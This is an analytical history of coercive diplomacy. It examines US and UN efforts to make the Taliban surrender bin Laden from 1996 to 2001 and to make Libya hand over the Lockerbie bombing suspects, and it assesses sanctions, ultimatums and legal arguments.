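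A government that makes such a demand has to decide what to ask for, what evidence to show, how long to wait, what to offer and whether to bargain. Declassified cables show how American officials handled these choices. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has obtained many of the cables. Its *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004) describes a State Department summary of more than 30 approaches to the Taliban between 1996 and the summer of 2001. A later posting (National Security Archive, 2005) puts the total at 33, of which 30 were made under President Clinton and three under President Bush.

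### What to ask for

American officials first pressed the Taliban to expel bin Laden. In March 1997 Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, an influential member of the Taliban's inner council, asked them where bin Laden should go, since Saudi Arabia had already expelled him to Sudan, and Sudan to Afghanistan. That December a Taliban delegate told Assistant Secretary of State Karl Inderfurth that bin Laden would only move to Iran and cause more trouble, according to a cable in Gandhi's collection *The Taliban File* (2003). The Taliban had an interest in giving these answers, but they were right that expulsion could simply move the threat to another country.

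After al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in August 1998, the United States indicted bin Laden and wanted him for trial. In October, William Milam, the US ambassador to Pakistan, told Pakistan's foreign secretary that Washington would discuss its other disputes with the Taliban, especially over the status of women and girls, but had no flexibility on bin Laden. The demand for bin Laden was fairly modest by Alexander George's standards, because it concerned one foreigner and left the Taliban in power.

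The Taliban said that giving up bin Laden was a lot to ask, because tribal custom obliged them to shelter a guest and Afghans would overthrow them if they surrendered him. Yet their envoy to the UN had told an American official in September 1998 that 80 percent of Taliban officials opposed bin Laden's presence and that very few Afghans favoured it. He named Omar as the main reason bin Laden was still in Afghanistan. American diplomats therefore had to guess whether the Taliban were unable to hand bin Laden over or Omar was refusing to.

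### What evidence to show

Two days after American missiles struck Afghanistan in August 1998, Omar telephoned the State Department and asked for proof of bin Laden's guilt. The next day the department sent an outline of its case, which included an earlier plot to blow up American airliners over the Pacific. The Taliban found the outline "too general" and then gave the United States until November 20 to submit evidence to their Supreme Court.

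The court found the evidence insufficient. It had not received a video the Americans supplied because, according to Omar's close aide Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, the video contained nothing new. Even Muttawakil told the Americans that the leadership in Kandahar, Omar's base, did not think the ruling had resolved the matter.

Bin Laden then supplied some evidence himself in interviews that December, when he called for the killing of American, British and Israeli civilians and claimed a right to use weapons of mass destruction. A Taliban envoy said that the movement had let him speak so that he could renounce terrorism, and that he had tricked them, but the Taliban still let him stay. On July 2, 2001, the Taliban's deputy foreign minister told Milam that nobody had convicted bin Laden and that the Taliban still considered him innocent, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

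The Taliban's request for evidence therefore looks more like a way to gain time than a condition the United States could have met. A coercing state may still need to publish its evidence, because other governments will judge the demand by it. Fox News reported in *Taliban Cry Uncle, With Qualifications* that in October 2001 Washington shared its case with countries it wanted in its coalition but refused to discuss bin Laden's guilt with the Taliban. Washington was probably right that it could persuade those countries and not the Taliban, but its refusal left any Taliban official who wanted Omar to hand over bin Laden with less evidence to support the argument.

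### Deadlines and offers before September 2001

In October 1998 Milam said that Washington wanted the matter settled in days, not weeks or months, but it remained unsettled. Officials knew that the August missile strikes would soon stop frightening anyone, and an October cable called them "a wasting asset". In July 1999 Inderfurth warned of unspecified "further actions", and in June 2001 American officials repeated that they would hold the Taliban directly responsible for attacks by people who had trained in Afghanistan. This series of warnings was an example of what George called the "gradual turning of the screw".

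The Taliban chiefly wanted recognition as Afghanistan's government. Ehsan asked for it in 1997, and in February 2001 Taliban representatives hinted that they might trade bin Laden for it. A Pakistani official had suggested in 1998 that the United States buy him for a large sum. The American offer was much vaguer. In September 2000 Milam told a Taliban official that the United States was not trying to destroy the movement and that, once the bin Laden issue was resolved, the two sides would have "a different kind of relationship".

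Dawn lists other ideas from the declassified papers for breaking the impasse: a trial in a Muslim third country, a promise that bin Laden would not face the death penalty, and an American outline of what the Taliban would gain. The State Department held out for a trial in the United States. There was a case for this, since offering benefits in exchange for a fugitive could encourage other governments to harbor fugitives for gain, and recognition would have rewarded a regime that Washington also opposed over women's rights and drugs. However, Washington would have given up very little by outlining the benefits, and without an outline the Taliban had to guess what they would gain by complying.

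In October 1999 the Taliban suggested having a panel of Islamic scholars try bin Laden, or having the UN or the Organization of the Islamic Conference, an association of Muslim states, monitor him in Afghanistan. Monitoring would have replaced the demand for his surrender with one for restraint, and the Taliban had already failed to keep him away from reporters. A trial was closer to what Washington wanted, but the Taliban's own court had cleared him a year earlier, and much depended on who chose the scholars and whether anyone would carry out a guilty verdict.

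### How the Security Council worded the demand

On October 15, 1999, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1267, which demanded that the Taliban turn over bin Laden and restricted flights and funds. Resolution 1333, adopted on December 19, 2000, added an arms embargo and an order to close Taliban offices abroad. The United States and Russia sponsored it, and China and Malaysia abstained, according to the Arms Control Association (2001).

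The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1333 (2000)* was more carefully drafted than most of the American messages. It allowed the Taliban to hand bin Laden over to a country that had indicted him, to one that would pass him on to such a country, or to one that would arrest him and effectively bring him to justice. The last option allowed for a trial outside the United States, perhaps in a Muslim country, so on this point the Council was more flexible than the State Department.

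The resolution also set conditions for ending the new sanctions, which would start after a month and last for a year. If the Taliban surrendered bin Laden, closed the training camps and stopped sheltering terrorists before then, the Council "shall terminate" the measures. The Council also asked for UN confirmation that the camps had closed. It demanded an end to the opium trade but did not make this a condition for lifting the sanctions.

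The demand that the Taliban stop sheltering international terrorists in general was the weak point. Nobody could say exactly when the Taliban would have met it, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a decision that they had complied. The expiry date partly made up for this, because the sanctions would lapse after a year unless the Council voted to continue them.

The arms embargo created another problem because it applied only to territory under Taliban control, so the Northern Alliance, their enemy in the civil war, could still buy weapons. In March 2001 Jane's, the defence publisher, reported that the United States had joined Russia, India and Iran in a front against the Taliban that included support for the Alliance. A Taliban leader who read this had reason to doubt Milam's assurance that Washington was not trying to destroy his government. As the pressure became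 more severe, the promise of restraint became less believable, which is Pauly's assurance dilemma.

### The ultimatum of September 20, 2001

The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people. Two days later, the new US ambassador to Pakistan, Wendy Chamberlin, told President Pervez Musharraf that the time for dialogue with the Taliban was over, according to a cable in the National Security Archive's *Secret U.S. Message to Mullah Omar* (2011). The State Department still drafted an ultimatum. Its September 14 memo would have required the Taliban to surrender all known al-Qaeda associates, provide intelligence on the network and expel all terrorists. If the Taliban missed the deadline, planning for the use of force would begin within three days. The memo also recommended seeking subtle ways to split the Taliban leadership.

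General Mahmud Ahmed, the head of Pakistan's intelligence service, took a shorter list to Omar on September 17. The Taliban were to hand over bin Laden and 13 of his lieutenants and close all the training camps. Mahmud apparently told them that bin Laden could go to the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states and cannot try individuals. He reported that the Taliban's response "was not negative on all these points".

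On September 20 President Bush made his demands in public, in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001). He told the Taliban to:

- deliver all al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan to the United States;
- release foreigners whom they had unjustly imprisoned, and protect foreign journalists, diplomats and aid workers;
- close every terrorist training camp permanently;
- hand over every terrorist and everyone in their support structure;
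- give the United States full access to the camps.

Bush ruled out negotiation or discussion and told the Taliban to act immediately, but he set no date. He said they would share the terrorists' fate if they refused.

Access to the camps was a good demand because it would have let the United States check whether they had closed. The demand to hand over every terrorist and supporter was much less practical. It could have covered thousands of people, and the Taliban could never have proved that they had handed over the last one. The *Los Angeles Times* observed that the list of demands went far beyond any concession the Taliban had agreed to consider, and that Bush had offered no detailed evidence against bin Laden. Bush had also made the demands on live television, so the Taliban could not comply without submitting publicly.

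Bush had reasons to ask for so much. Bin Laden's surrender alone would have left an organisation that had just killed thousands of Americans free to plan further attacks. After dozens of fruitless conversations, more talk would have looked like an invitation to stall, and American forces needed time to deploy anyway. But a demand this broad is hard to tell apart from an announcement of war, and the Taliban could have read Bush's speech that way. On September 30, in a memo the Taliban had not seen, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld advised Bush to aim for new regimes in Afghanistan and at least one other state that supported terrorism.

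A week before the speech, American officials had made a different kind of demand of Pakistan. On September 13 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage gave Mahmud seven requests, including stopping al-Qaeda operatives at the border, cutting off fuel to the Taliban and granting American aircraft overflight and landing rights. Musharraf accepted all seven the next day. Most were actions his government could order and the Americans could observe, and they left him in office as a partner. But he did not abandon Pakistan's old clients as completely as Washington wanted. The National Security Archive notes that Pakistan later became a haven for the Taliban insurgency while also helping the United States fight it.

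### The clerics' reply and Pakistan's mediation

Hours before Bush spoke, about 1,000 Afghan clerics ended a two-day meeting on bin Laden by recommending that the Taliban persuade him to leave Afghanistan. PBS NewsHour's *Afghan Clerics Issue Edict on Bin Laden* (2001) describes this as a compromise between hardliners ready for war and clerics who wanted to spare the country an attack. Chandrasekaran wrote in *Clerics pressure bin Laden* (2001) that it was the first time Afghan leaders had distanced themselves from him. But the clerics set no deadline and said he should go of his own free will. The Taliban's embassy in Pakistan added that forcing him out would insult Islam.

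The White House rejected the edict at once because it would have let bin Laden move from one safe harbour to another (VOA, 2001). This was a fair objection. A week later the Taliban's ambassador to Pakistan, Abdul Salam Zaeef, said that Omar had endorsed the advice and that the Taliban had passed it on to bin Laden (King, 2001, *Taliban say bin Laden advised to leave Afghanistan voluntarily*), but bin Laden stayed in Afghanistan.

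Mahmud meanwhile kept trying to broker a deal. On September 24 he implored Chamberlin not to act in anger. He said that Omar was frightened and that it would be better for Afghans to deal with bin Laden themselves, since Afghanistan would fall back into warlordism without the Taliban. Chamberlin replied that Omar had not met a single American demand and that Mahmud's trip could not delay military planning. Four days later Mahmud returned without a deal, because Omar had agreed only to "think about" the proposals.

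Mahmud may not have told the Taliban what he told the Americans. In other accounts, Pakistani intelligence officers advised the Taliban, even in October, not to hand bin Laden over. If so, Washington had sent its demands through a service that wanted the Taliban to refuse them. A mediator with influence is useful mainly because of its close ties to the host, but those ties also give it interests of its own.

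The Americans had one direct channel to the Taliban through Robert Grenier, the CIA's station chief in Pakistan. In late September he met Mullah Osmani, whom the agency regarded as the second-ranking Taliban official. The historian and journalist Gareth Porter describes their talks at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, drawing on the memoirs of the CIA's director, George Tenet. Grenier said the Taliban could hand bin Laden over, let the Americans find him, or "administer justice themselves" in a way that clearly removed him as a threat. Osmani refused all three options. On October 2 he also refused Grenier's suggestion that he overthrow Omar and announce bin Laden's surrender on the radio.

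### The bombing and the legal letter

On October 7 Washington asked Pakistan to deliver a private message to Omar, warning that any further attack by people connected to Afghanistan would bring a devastating response, in which "every pillar of the Taliban regime will be destroyed". The message also told him that handing over all al-Qaeda leaders was in the interest of his own survival. The warning about further attacks was deterrence, and the pressure to hand over the leaders was compellence. American bombing began the same day, before Omar had time to comply.

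That day John Negroponte, the US ambassador to the UN, informed the Security Council that the United States was acting in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. His one-page *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* sets out the American legal case. Negroponte wrote that Washington had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaeda had played a central role in the attacks. He argued that the Taliban had made those attacks possible by letting al-Qaeda use their territory as a base, and had refused to change this policy "despite every effort" by the United States and others. He said the strikes would prevent and deter further attacks, and that the targets would include Taliban military installations as well as al-Qaeda camps.

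Negroponte justified targeting the Taliban by citing their support for al-Qaeda and their decision to shelter it. He did not say that they had ordered or directed the attacks, and he did not explain what legal rule made a government a lawful target for supporting and sheltering such a group. He also warned that self-defence might require action against other organisations and states. According to RFE/RL, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan issued a statement that treated the strikes as consistent with the Charter.

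The claim of "every effort" is true of the years before September 2001 if it means asking repeatedly. It is harder to defend for the four weeks afterwards, when Bush publicly refused to negotiate. Still, the failed requests helped the Americans argue that force was necessary, as self-defence requires, because they could point to five years of peaceful attempts.

### The October offers

The Taliban's terms began to change after the bombing started. On October 11 Bush offered them what he called a second chance, saying he would reconsider the bombing if they gave up bin Laden and his people that day. They refused, as The Independent reported in *Taliban rejects Bush's second chance offer*. But on October 14 Haji Abdul Kabir, one of the most senior Taliban officials, told foreign reporters in Jalalabad that if the Americans stopped bombing and provided evidence, bin Laden could go to a third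 country that would never come under American pressure. *Bush says no to new offer by Taliban*, a Reuters report in Dawn, pointed out that Kabir no longer insisted on a Muslim country.

Kabir declined to name a country until he had seen the evidence. He also said that there were no terrorist camps in Afghanistan, and that once the Taliban had evidence, "negotiations can start". He was therefore offering only to discuss a transfer. Administration officials called the offer a delaying tactic, according to The Seattle Times (2001). When a reporter asked Bush about it, he said there was nothing to negotiate and added, "I don't know what the offer is" (*Exchange With Reporters on Returning From Camp David, Maryland*, 2001).

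Muttawakil, by then foreign minister, later claimed to have gone further. He told Porter that at a secret meeting in Islamabad on October 15 he had dropped the request for evidence and offered to have bin Laden tried either in the custody of the Organization of the Islamic Conference or by a special court that Afghanistan would set up with two other Muslim governments. The New York Times reported at the time that he had held secret talks in Pakistan, but had promised only to try to arrange a handover in return for a bombing pause of two or three days. Dawn reported that a senior State Department official had told reporters there was no sign Muttawakil had even visited Islamabad. The claim of a larger offer rests on Muttawakil's own recollection years later, when he was living in Kabul with the new government's approval.

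### Were the offers genuine?

The State Department's list of contacts supports the view that the Taliban were stalling. They repeated the same answers for three years, withheld evidence from their own court and broke a promise to keep bin Laden quiet. Each time they suggested that he could be tried or could leave, they left out the country, the date or the means of getting him there.

*Separating the Taliban from al-Qaeda* (Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, 2011) draws on documents and interviews with Taliban officials. According to Common Dreams' summary of the study, bin Laden plotted against the United States in violation of Omar's direct orders. In July 1999 two leading Arab militants wrote to bin Laden about a "crisis" with Omar and feared that the Taliban might throw them out of Afghanistan. Mullah Mohammed Rabbani, the leading figure in the Taliban faction that wanted bin Laden gone,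 died in April 2001. *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory* (2023) likewise treats the belief that the two movements were strategic allies as the most damaging American assumption of the war.

Omar refused to hand bin Laden over despite the friction between the two groups. Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn explain that he valued bin Laden as a link to the wider Muslim world, feared losing his few allies there and wanted to keep the support of Pakistan, which was encouraging him to hold out. But their evidence suggests that some Taliban officials were sincere when they told American diplomats they wanted to be rid of bin Laden.

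Critics say Washington never gave those officials a way to do it. Milton Bearden, who ran the CIA's station in Pakistan in the 1980s, thought the Taliban had been asking for help in giving bin Laden up, while the Americans only repeated their demand. The critics are largely right about the public diplomacy, but they overlook Grenier's third option, under which the Taliban could have dealt with bin Laden themselves without handing a Muslim guest to the United States. Osmani turned that option down when an American attack was plainly coming.

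The Americans could have tested the October offers by naming an acceptable country and a date, and continuing to bomb until a plane took off with bin Laden on board. Resolution 1333 already contained suitable wording for the demand. Omar would probably have refused, since he had refused everything else and nobody in the movement had shown they could overrule him. A refusal would have done Washington little harm and would have settled the argument over the offers. But by then Washington wanted to destroy both al-Qaeda and the Taliban, according to a National Security Council strategy paper of October 16, and a successful handover would have made destroying the Taliban much harder to justify.

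### What the invasion achieved and missed

On October 15 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the Northern Alliance could not take Kabul as things stood. The Alliance had about 10,000 troops and 40 tanks against roughly 7,000 Taliban soldiers and 130 tanks. American air power and special forces changed that balance within weeks, and the Alliance entered the city on November 13. The United States had stopped trying to change Omar's mind and removed his government, an example of what Schelling calls brute force.

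Capturing bin Laden was a separate task, and the United States was badly prepared for it. On November 12 the CIA learned that he had left Kandahar for the caves of Tora Bora, near the Pakistani border. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, had no troops in place to block the way out. He asked the army's regional command for some, but it had neither the soldiers nor the aircraft. Musharraf agreed to send 60,000 men, but moving them would have taken an American airlift of hundreds of helicopters. Bin Laden escaped into Pakistan, where he evaded the United States for more than nine years.

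Porter concludes that Bush gave up his only chance to stop bin Laden when he rejected the Taliban's October offer. That assumes the offer was real, which is far from certain. Porter's criticism of the military planning is stronger. Overthrowing a host government removes the one authority that might have been able to arrest the sheltered actor, so the coercing state needs forces ready to catch him when he flees. Rumsfeld had told Bush in September that finding a few hundred terrorists in caves was not America's strong suit.

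The Taliban also recovered. Their senior leaders met in Pakistan in November 2002 and decided to join the new Afghan political system, according to a former official whom Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn interviewed. They wanted an assurance against arrest, but the Afghan government and the United States refused to give one. Muttawakil had acted as a go-between that year and ended up in American detention. *Unbeatable* (2018) attributes the insurgency's later success partly to the Taliban's social ties and their ability to adapt militarily. In 2020 the United States signed an agreement with them.

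### How often military threats succeed

The Taliban's refusal was not unusual. Art and Cronin found a success rate of 32 percent, based on a small number of cases that researchers studied one by one and judged as successes or failures.

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), by the political scientist Todd Sechser, covers a larger set of 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened military force if it refused. The targets complied fully in roughly 40 percent of them. Sechser has also argued that great military power can make a threat less effective, because a weak target expects a strong coercer to make further demands and resists the first one to discourage them. Omar had reason to fear this, since American demands grew from one man in 1998 to every terrorist in Afghanistan in 2001.

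Governments usually threaten force after easier methods have failed, so the targets in both collections are likely to be unusually stubborn. Neither collection includes hosts that hand someone over after a private request, before anyone has threatened them.

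## Sanctions until surrender: Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

In April 1999, while the Taliban were still refusing to give up bin Laden, Libya handed over two men whom American and British prosecutors had charged with blowing up an airliner. It did so after seven years of UN sanctions, and only after the United States and Britain had changed their terms.

A bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on December 21, 1988, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. On November 14, 1991, after an investigation of almost three years, American and Scottish prosecutors charged Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah, whom they identified as Libyan intelligence agents. Unlike in bin Laden's case, the American and British governments believed that the host state had carried out the attack through the men it was now sheltering.

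The United States bombed Libya in April 1986 after an attack on a Berlin nightclub. Schwartz (2007), a State Department lawyer who took part in the later talks with Libya, suggests several reasons in *Dealing with a “Rogue State”* why it did not do so again after the Lockerbie bombing. The 1986 strikes had not stopped Libyan terrorism and may even have provoked the Lockerbie bombing. Other governments had disapproved of the strikes, and a claim of self-defence would have looked weak three years after Lockerbie.

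Instead, on November 27, 1991, the United States and Britain demanded that Libya surrender the suspects for trial, accept responsibility for its officials' actions, disclose everything it knew and pay compensation. With France, which was investigating the 1989 bombing of a French airliner, they also demanded that Libya renounce terrorism. Schwartz points out that Libya could hardly accept responsibility or pay compensation without conceding that the suspects were guilty, although a criminal court would presume them innocent. Other governments found it much easier to support the demand for a trial than the other demands.

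### What the sanctions covered and what they cost

The Security Council first urged Libya to respond to these demands in Resolution 731, which it adopted unanimously on January 21, 1992. According to *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (Hurd, 2005), the sponsors had waited until January because Cuba and Yemen, two likely opponents, were due to leave the Council at the end of December. The resolution was not binding and contained no penalties.

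The Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya on March 31, 1992, in Resolution 748, which passed with ten votes in favor and five abstentions. The resolution banned flights to and from Libya and the sale of arms and aircraft parts to it, and required governments to reduce the size of Libya's diplomatic missions. On November 11, 1993, the Council added Resolution 883, which froze Libyan government funds abroad and banned the supply of some oil equipment.

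Libya could still sell its oil, even though crude made up 85 percent of its exports in 1991. Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya, and Spain, Germany and France were also large customers. The UN Security Council (1993) exempted new income from oil and farm exports from the asset freeze if buyers paid it into separate accounts. Allowing oil sales made the sanctions much weaker but easier to sustain, because the states enforcing them gave up little. American proposals for an oil embargo never gained enough support.

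The equipment ban put slower pressure on the same industry. MEES's *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Libya* (1993), a report in the oil trade press, predicted that a shortage of parts could eventually hamper exports and refining. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, and Washington already refused to sell it parts. In 1999 the head of Libya's National Oil Corporation told an interviewer that his staff had gone to junkyards for old parts to recondition.

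The total cost of the sanctions to Libya is hard to estimate. According to Hurd, exports fell by 11 percent in 1992 and 24 percent in 1993. Jentleson and Whytock report that the economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993 and that growth averaged less than 1 percent a year from 1992 to 1998, but they attribute this partly to low oil prices and mismanagement by Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Libya told the UN in 1997 that it had lost $23.5 billion, a figure it had good reason to inflate. Libya had time to move its money before the asset freeze, which probably limited the damage. Jaleh Dashti-Gibson and Richard Conroy, whom Schwartz cites, judged the economic effects modest but thought that hardship and diplomatic isolation together made Libya want relief.

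### Extradite or prosecute

Libya based its legal defence on the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on attacks against civil aircraft that all three countries had joined. Under Article 7, a state that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute (*aut dedere aut judicare*). Many treaties on terrorism contain a similar clause, which is meant to deny suspects a safe haven while still letting states refuse to extradite their own citizens, as many do.

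Libya said it had chosen to prosecute the suspects itself. It had no extradition treaty with the United States or Britain, and its law forbade the extradition of Libyans. A Libyan judge had opened an investigation and asked both countries for their evidence, but they declined to provide it. Libya argued that the Montreal Convention obliged them to help.

The wording of the treaty gave this argument reasonable support. But the duty to extradite or prosecute works only if the host makes a genuine effort to prosecute, and Libya was proposing to investigate its own intelligence service for a crime that its government might have ordered. The convention has no express exception for that situation. Schwartz suggests that the United States could have argued that Libya, through its complicity, had forfeited the right to choose between extradition and prosecution.

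In March 1992 Libya sued the United States and the United Kingdom at the International Court of Justice. It asked for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect a party's rights until the judges decide the case. Libya wanted the Court to bar both countries from using threats or force to make it hand over the suspects. The Security Council adopted Resolution 748 after the hearings but before the Court ruled on the request.

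Because of the new resolution, the Court refused Libya's request for an interim order on April 14, by 11 votes to 5. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The Court found that, on first examination, the resolution therefore took priority over the Montreal Convention, but it did not decide whether the resolution was lawful. The judges did not think it appropriate to protect whatever rights the convention had given Libya with an interim order that contradicted the Council.

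In February 1998 the Court ruled in Libya's favour that it could hear the case. It assessed its jurisdiction as of the date Libya sued, four weeks before Resolution 748. The parties withdrew the case in 2003, before the Court had decided whether it could overrule the Security Council.

Anthony Aust, a British government lawyer who worked on the case, dismisses the proceedings as a "sideshow". In *Lockerbie*, Aust (2000) credits the eventual trial to inventive lawyers and persistent diplomats. He is right that the Court did not bring the suspects to trial, but the lawsuit was very useful to Libya politically, because Libya could tell other governments that a legal dispute was still before the judges. Qaddafi's son later wrote that the 1998 ruling had particularly helped win support from African and Arab organisations.

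### How the coalition frayed

The United States and Britain had defended the sanctions as a measured, lawful response to a state defying the international community. In Hurd's account, Libya won support by appealing to the same values. It asked why the Council was punishing a country before any court had convicted anyone. It offered to deliver the suspects to the UN Development Programme's office in Tripoli, to the UN secretary-general or to the International Court. The Council reviewed the sanctions every four months, and before each review Libya sent it a new account of the damage they had caused and of the governments and organisations that had criticised them. Libya also publicised other countries' violations while concealing its own smuggling.

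Libya flew pilgrims to Mecca in 1995 in defiance of the flight ban, and in 1997 Washington accused Niger and Nigeria of making unauthorised flights to Tripoli. The Organization of African Unity broke decisively with the ban in June 1998, resolving that its members could ignore it from September. Leaders or officials of several African states, including Chad, Mali and Sudan, flew in that September to celebrate the anniversary of Qaddafi's revolution.

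Hurd found no sign that the planes carried significant banned cargo. The flights mattered because the Council depends on other states to enforce its decisions, and open defiance over Libya could have encouraged defiance in other cases. Hurd argues that the United States and Britain compromised to protect the Council's authority, which was useful to them well beyond Libya. The timing partly supports this, since the two governments made their offer in August, two months after the African vote but before the September flights, so they were reacting to the threat of mass defiance.

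The rival explanation is "sanctions fatigue". Richard Haass, an American foreign policy scholar, has argued that sanctions tend to erode over time as public anger fades and enforcement becomes more expensive. If so, Libya might have gained the same result by waiting. Hurd replies that Libya's legal arguments made it easier for African governments to break the ban, because they could say they were acting on principle instead of admitting to a violation. Some of them also had more ordinary motives. Gambia reportedly made its flight to thank Libya for paying Gambia's overdue UN contributions. Still, governments that were merely tired of the sanctions could have broken them quietly, but the African states announced their decision to the Security Council.

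Washington had also made the coalition harder to hold together. A 1996 American law threatened sanctions against foreign companies that invested more than $40 million in Libya's oil industry. European governments saw this as an attempt to impose American law on their firms, and some made it illegal for companies to comply with it.

### A Scottish court in the Netherlands

In 1994, Libya proposed a trial before Scottish judges in The Hague, but American officials refused to compromise on the location. By 1998 they were willing to test whether Libya was sincere. On August 24, the United States and Britain offered a trial under Scottish law at Camp Zeist, a disused American air base in the Netherlands. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright called the offer "take-it-or-leave-it".

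The plan required Britain to change its law so that three Scottish judges could try the men abroad without a jury. The Dutch signed a treaty allowing a foreign court to sit in the Netherlands, and wanted a binding Security Council resolution to protect the arrangement from challenges in Dutch courts. The Council adopted Resolution 1192 on August 27, which also stated that the sanctions would be suspended as soon as the suspects arrived for trial and Libya had satisfied the French investigators.

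That promise gave Libya a clear reward for an act that everyone could observe. The Council had signalled in 1993 that it might suspend the sanctions after a handover, but at that time the suspects would have had to go to Britain or the United States. The promise also carried a risk for the United States and Britain, because although the Council had said it would restore the sanctions if Libya ignored the remaining demands, this would not happen automatically, and few governments would have been eager to reimpose them.

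Talks continued for another seven months despite Albright's warning. Libya wanted to know whether the men could go home if acquitted, and whether they could be arrested for something else while in the Netherlands. The United States and Britain promised the men safe passage home after an acquittal, ruled out arresting them during the trial for earlier offences, and accepted international observers. They still insisted that the men, if convicted, serve their sentences in Britain.

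Qaddafi was also worried about his own position. On February 17, 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan wrote to him that the suspects would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime". Annan also passed on an assurance that the two governments did not intend to interview the men about matters unrelated to the trial. South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, gave Qaddafi similar assurances and announced the agreement beside him in Tripoli on March 19. Qaddafi had little reason to trust Washington, which had bombed his home in 1986. Annan and Mandela could not control Washington, but a broken promise would have embarrassed them as well as the Americans, which probably made their assurances easier to believe.

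On April 5, 1999, a UN aircraft flew the suspects to the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions the same day. Libya maintained that the two men had gone voluntarily, so it could say it had never extradited a citizen.

### Did the deal protect the regime?

The most serious objection to the agreement is that it let the people who ordered the bombing escape justice. Hurd describes Annan's letter as a written assurance that the investigation would not go beyond the two suspects or endanger their superiors. The passages that Jentleson and Whytock quote only limit what investigators could ask the two men and contain no promise of immunity for anyone else. Schwartz thinks Libya was probably expressing a fear, real or pretended, that interrogators would pressure the men into falsely accusing other officials.

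Even on the narrower reading, prosecutors gave up the option of offering a defendant leniency for testimony about his superiors, one of their best ways of reaching those people. Schwartz wrote in 2007 that the case had led to no further indictments, although most observers believed there had been a wider conspiracy. The United States charged a third Libyan in 2020, nine years after rebels overthrew and killed Qaddafi.

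Without the assurance there might have been no trial, since Qaddafi was unlikely to hand over witnesses against himself. Victims' families could reasonably find that unsatisfactory. A government that bargains with the person suspected of being responsible for a crime has to choose between a limited trial and a demand that the suspect will almost certainly refuse.

The assurance also did not protect Qaddafi indefinitely. In 2011 American, British and French aircraft bombed his forces during the rebellion that removed him. The bombing gave other host states a reason to wonder how long a deal would keep them safe, although it did not break the promises of 1999, which concerned the trial.

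### The verdict and the settlement

The trial opened on May 3, 2000. On January 31, 2001, the judges convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah. They concluded that the plot was Libyan in origin but named no other officials. Acquitting both men would have strengthened Libya's claim of innocence and made the other demands very hard to pursue. Schwartz regards this as the main danger of tying diplomacy to a criminal trial.

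American and British diplomats negotiated with Libya over the remaining demands, while lawyers for the victims' families negotiated compensation. In August 2003 Libya told the Security Council that it accepted "responsibility for the actions of its officials", and it put $2.7 billion into an escrow account. Each victim's estate would receive $4 million when the UN ended its sanctions, another $4 million if the United States lifted certain sanctions of its own, and a final $2 million if it removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. These conditions gave the families a financial interest in lifting the sanctions, which surprised the American officials who had left the compensation negotiations to private lawyers.

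France then threatened to veto the lifting of UN sanctions until Libya agreed to pay more compensation for the bombing of the French airliner, although France had already told the UN that Libya had met French demands. The Council lifted the sanctions on September 12, 2003.

### Testing the three conditions

Jentleson and Whytock apply their three tests of coercive diplomacy to Libya: *proportionality* between ends and means, *reciprocity* in trading concessions for rewards, and *coercive credibility*, a believable threat of consequences for refusal. They divide American policy into three periods.

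| Period | Proportionality | Reciprocity | Coercive credibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1988 | No: Washington wanted to remove Qaddafi but used limited means | No | Yes: air strikes and US sanctions | Libya continued to support terrorism |
| 1989–1998 | Yes: the aim was now a change of policy | No: Washington rebuffed Libyan approaches | Yes: UN sanctions, and threats against chemical weapons plants | Less terrorism, but no handover |
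| 1999–2003 | Yes | Yes: step-by-step rewards | Yes: US sanctions, intelligence and the example of Iraq | Handover, settlement and an end to Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes |

The case for reciprocity is the strongest. In early 1992 Libyan representatives approached William Rogers, a former official, and Gary Hart, a former senator, and seemed flexible about the suspects. The State Department told Hart that there would be no discussions until Libya turned the men over. Libya surrendered them only after the United States and Britain had offered a specific exchange. Nobody made that offer in 1992 or 1994, so we don't know whether it would have worked then.

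Proportionality also seems to have mattered, since Qaddafi repeatedly asked for assurances that the aim was not to overthrow him. Coercive credibility explains the handover less well, because the UN sanctions were losing support in 1998 and Libya might have expected them to collapse if it held out a little longer. Libya may still have wanted the existing sanctions lifted, even if it did not fear tougher ones. It had also proposed much of the plan, so refusing it would have lost Libya some of the sympathy it had spent years building.

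Conditions inside Libya had also changed. Oil fell to $12 a barrel in 1998. Fighting with Islamist groups had killed an estimated 600 people since 1995, and Qaddafi had begun to side with officials who wanted foreign investment over those who wanted to keep defying the West. These pressures are the other half of Jentleson and Whytock's explanation. Because so much changed at about the same time in a single country, the case can't show how much each condition contributed, or whether the deal would have worked on a more secure ruler.

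### How often sanctions work

The best-known attempt to count successful sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition covers 115 cases that began between 1914 and 1990 and judges 40 of them successful, or about 34 percent. The economists gave each case two scores from one to four, one for how far the target did what the coercer wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted nine or more as a success, so a case could qualify even if the target complied only in part and other pressures helped.

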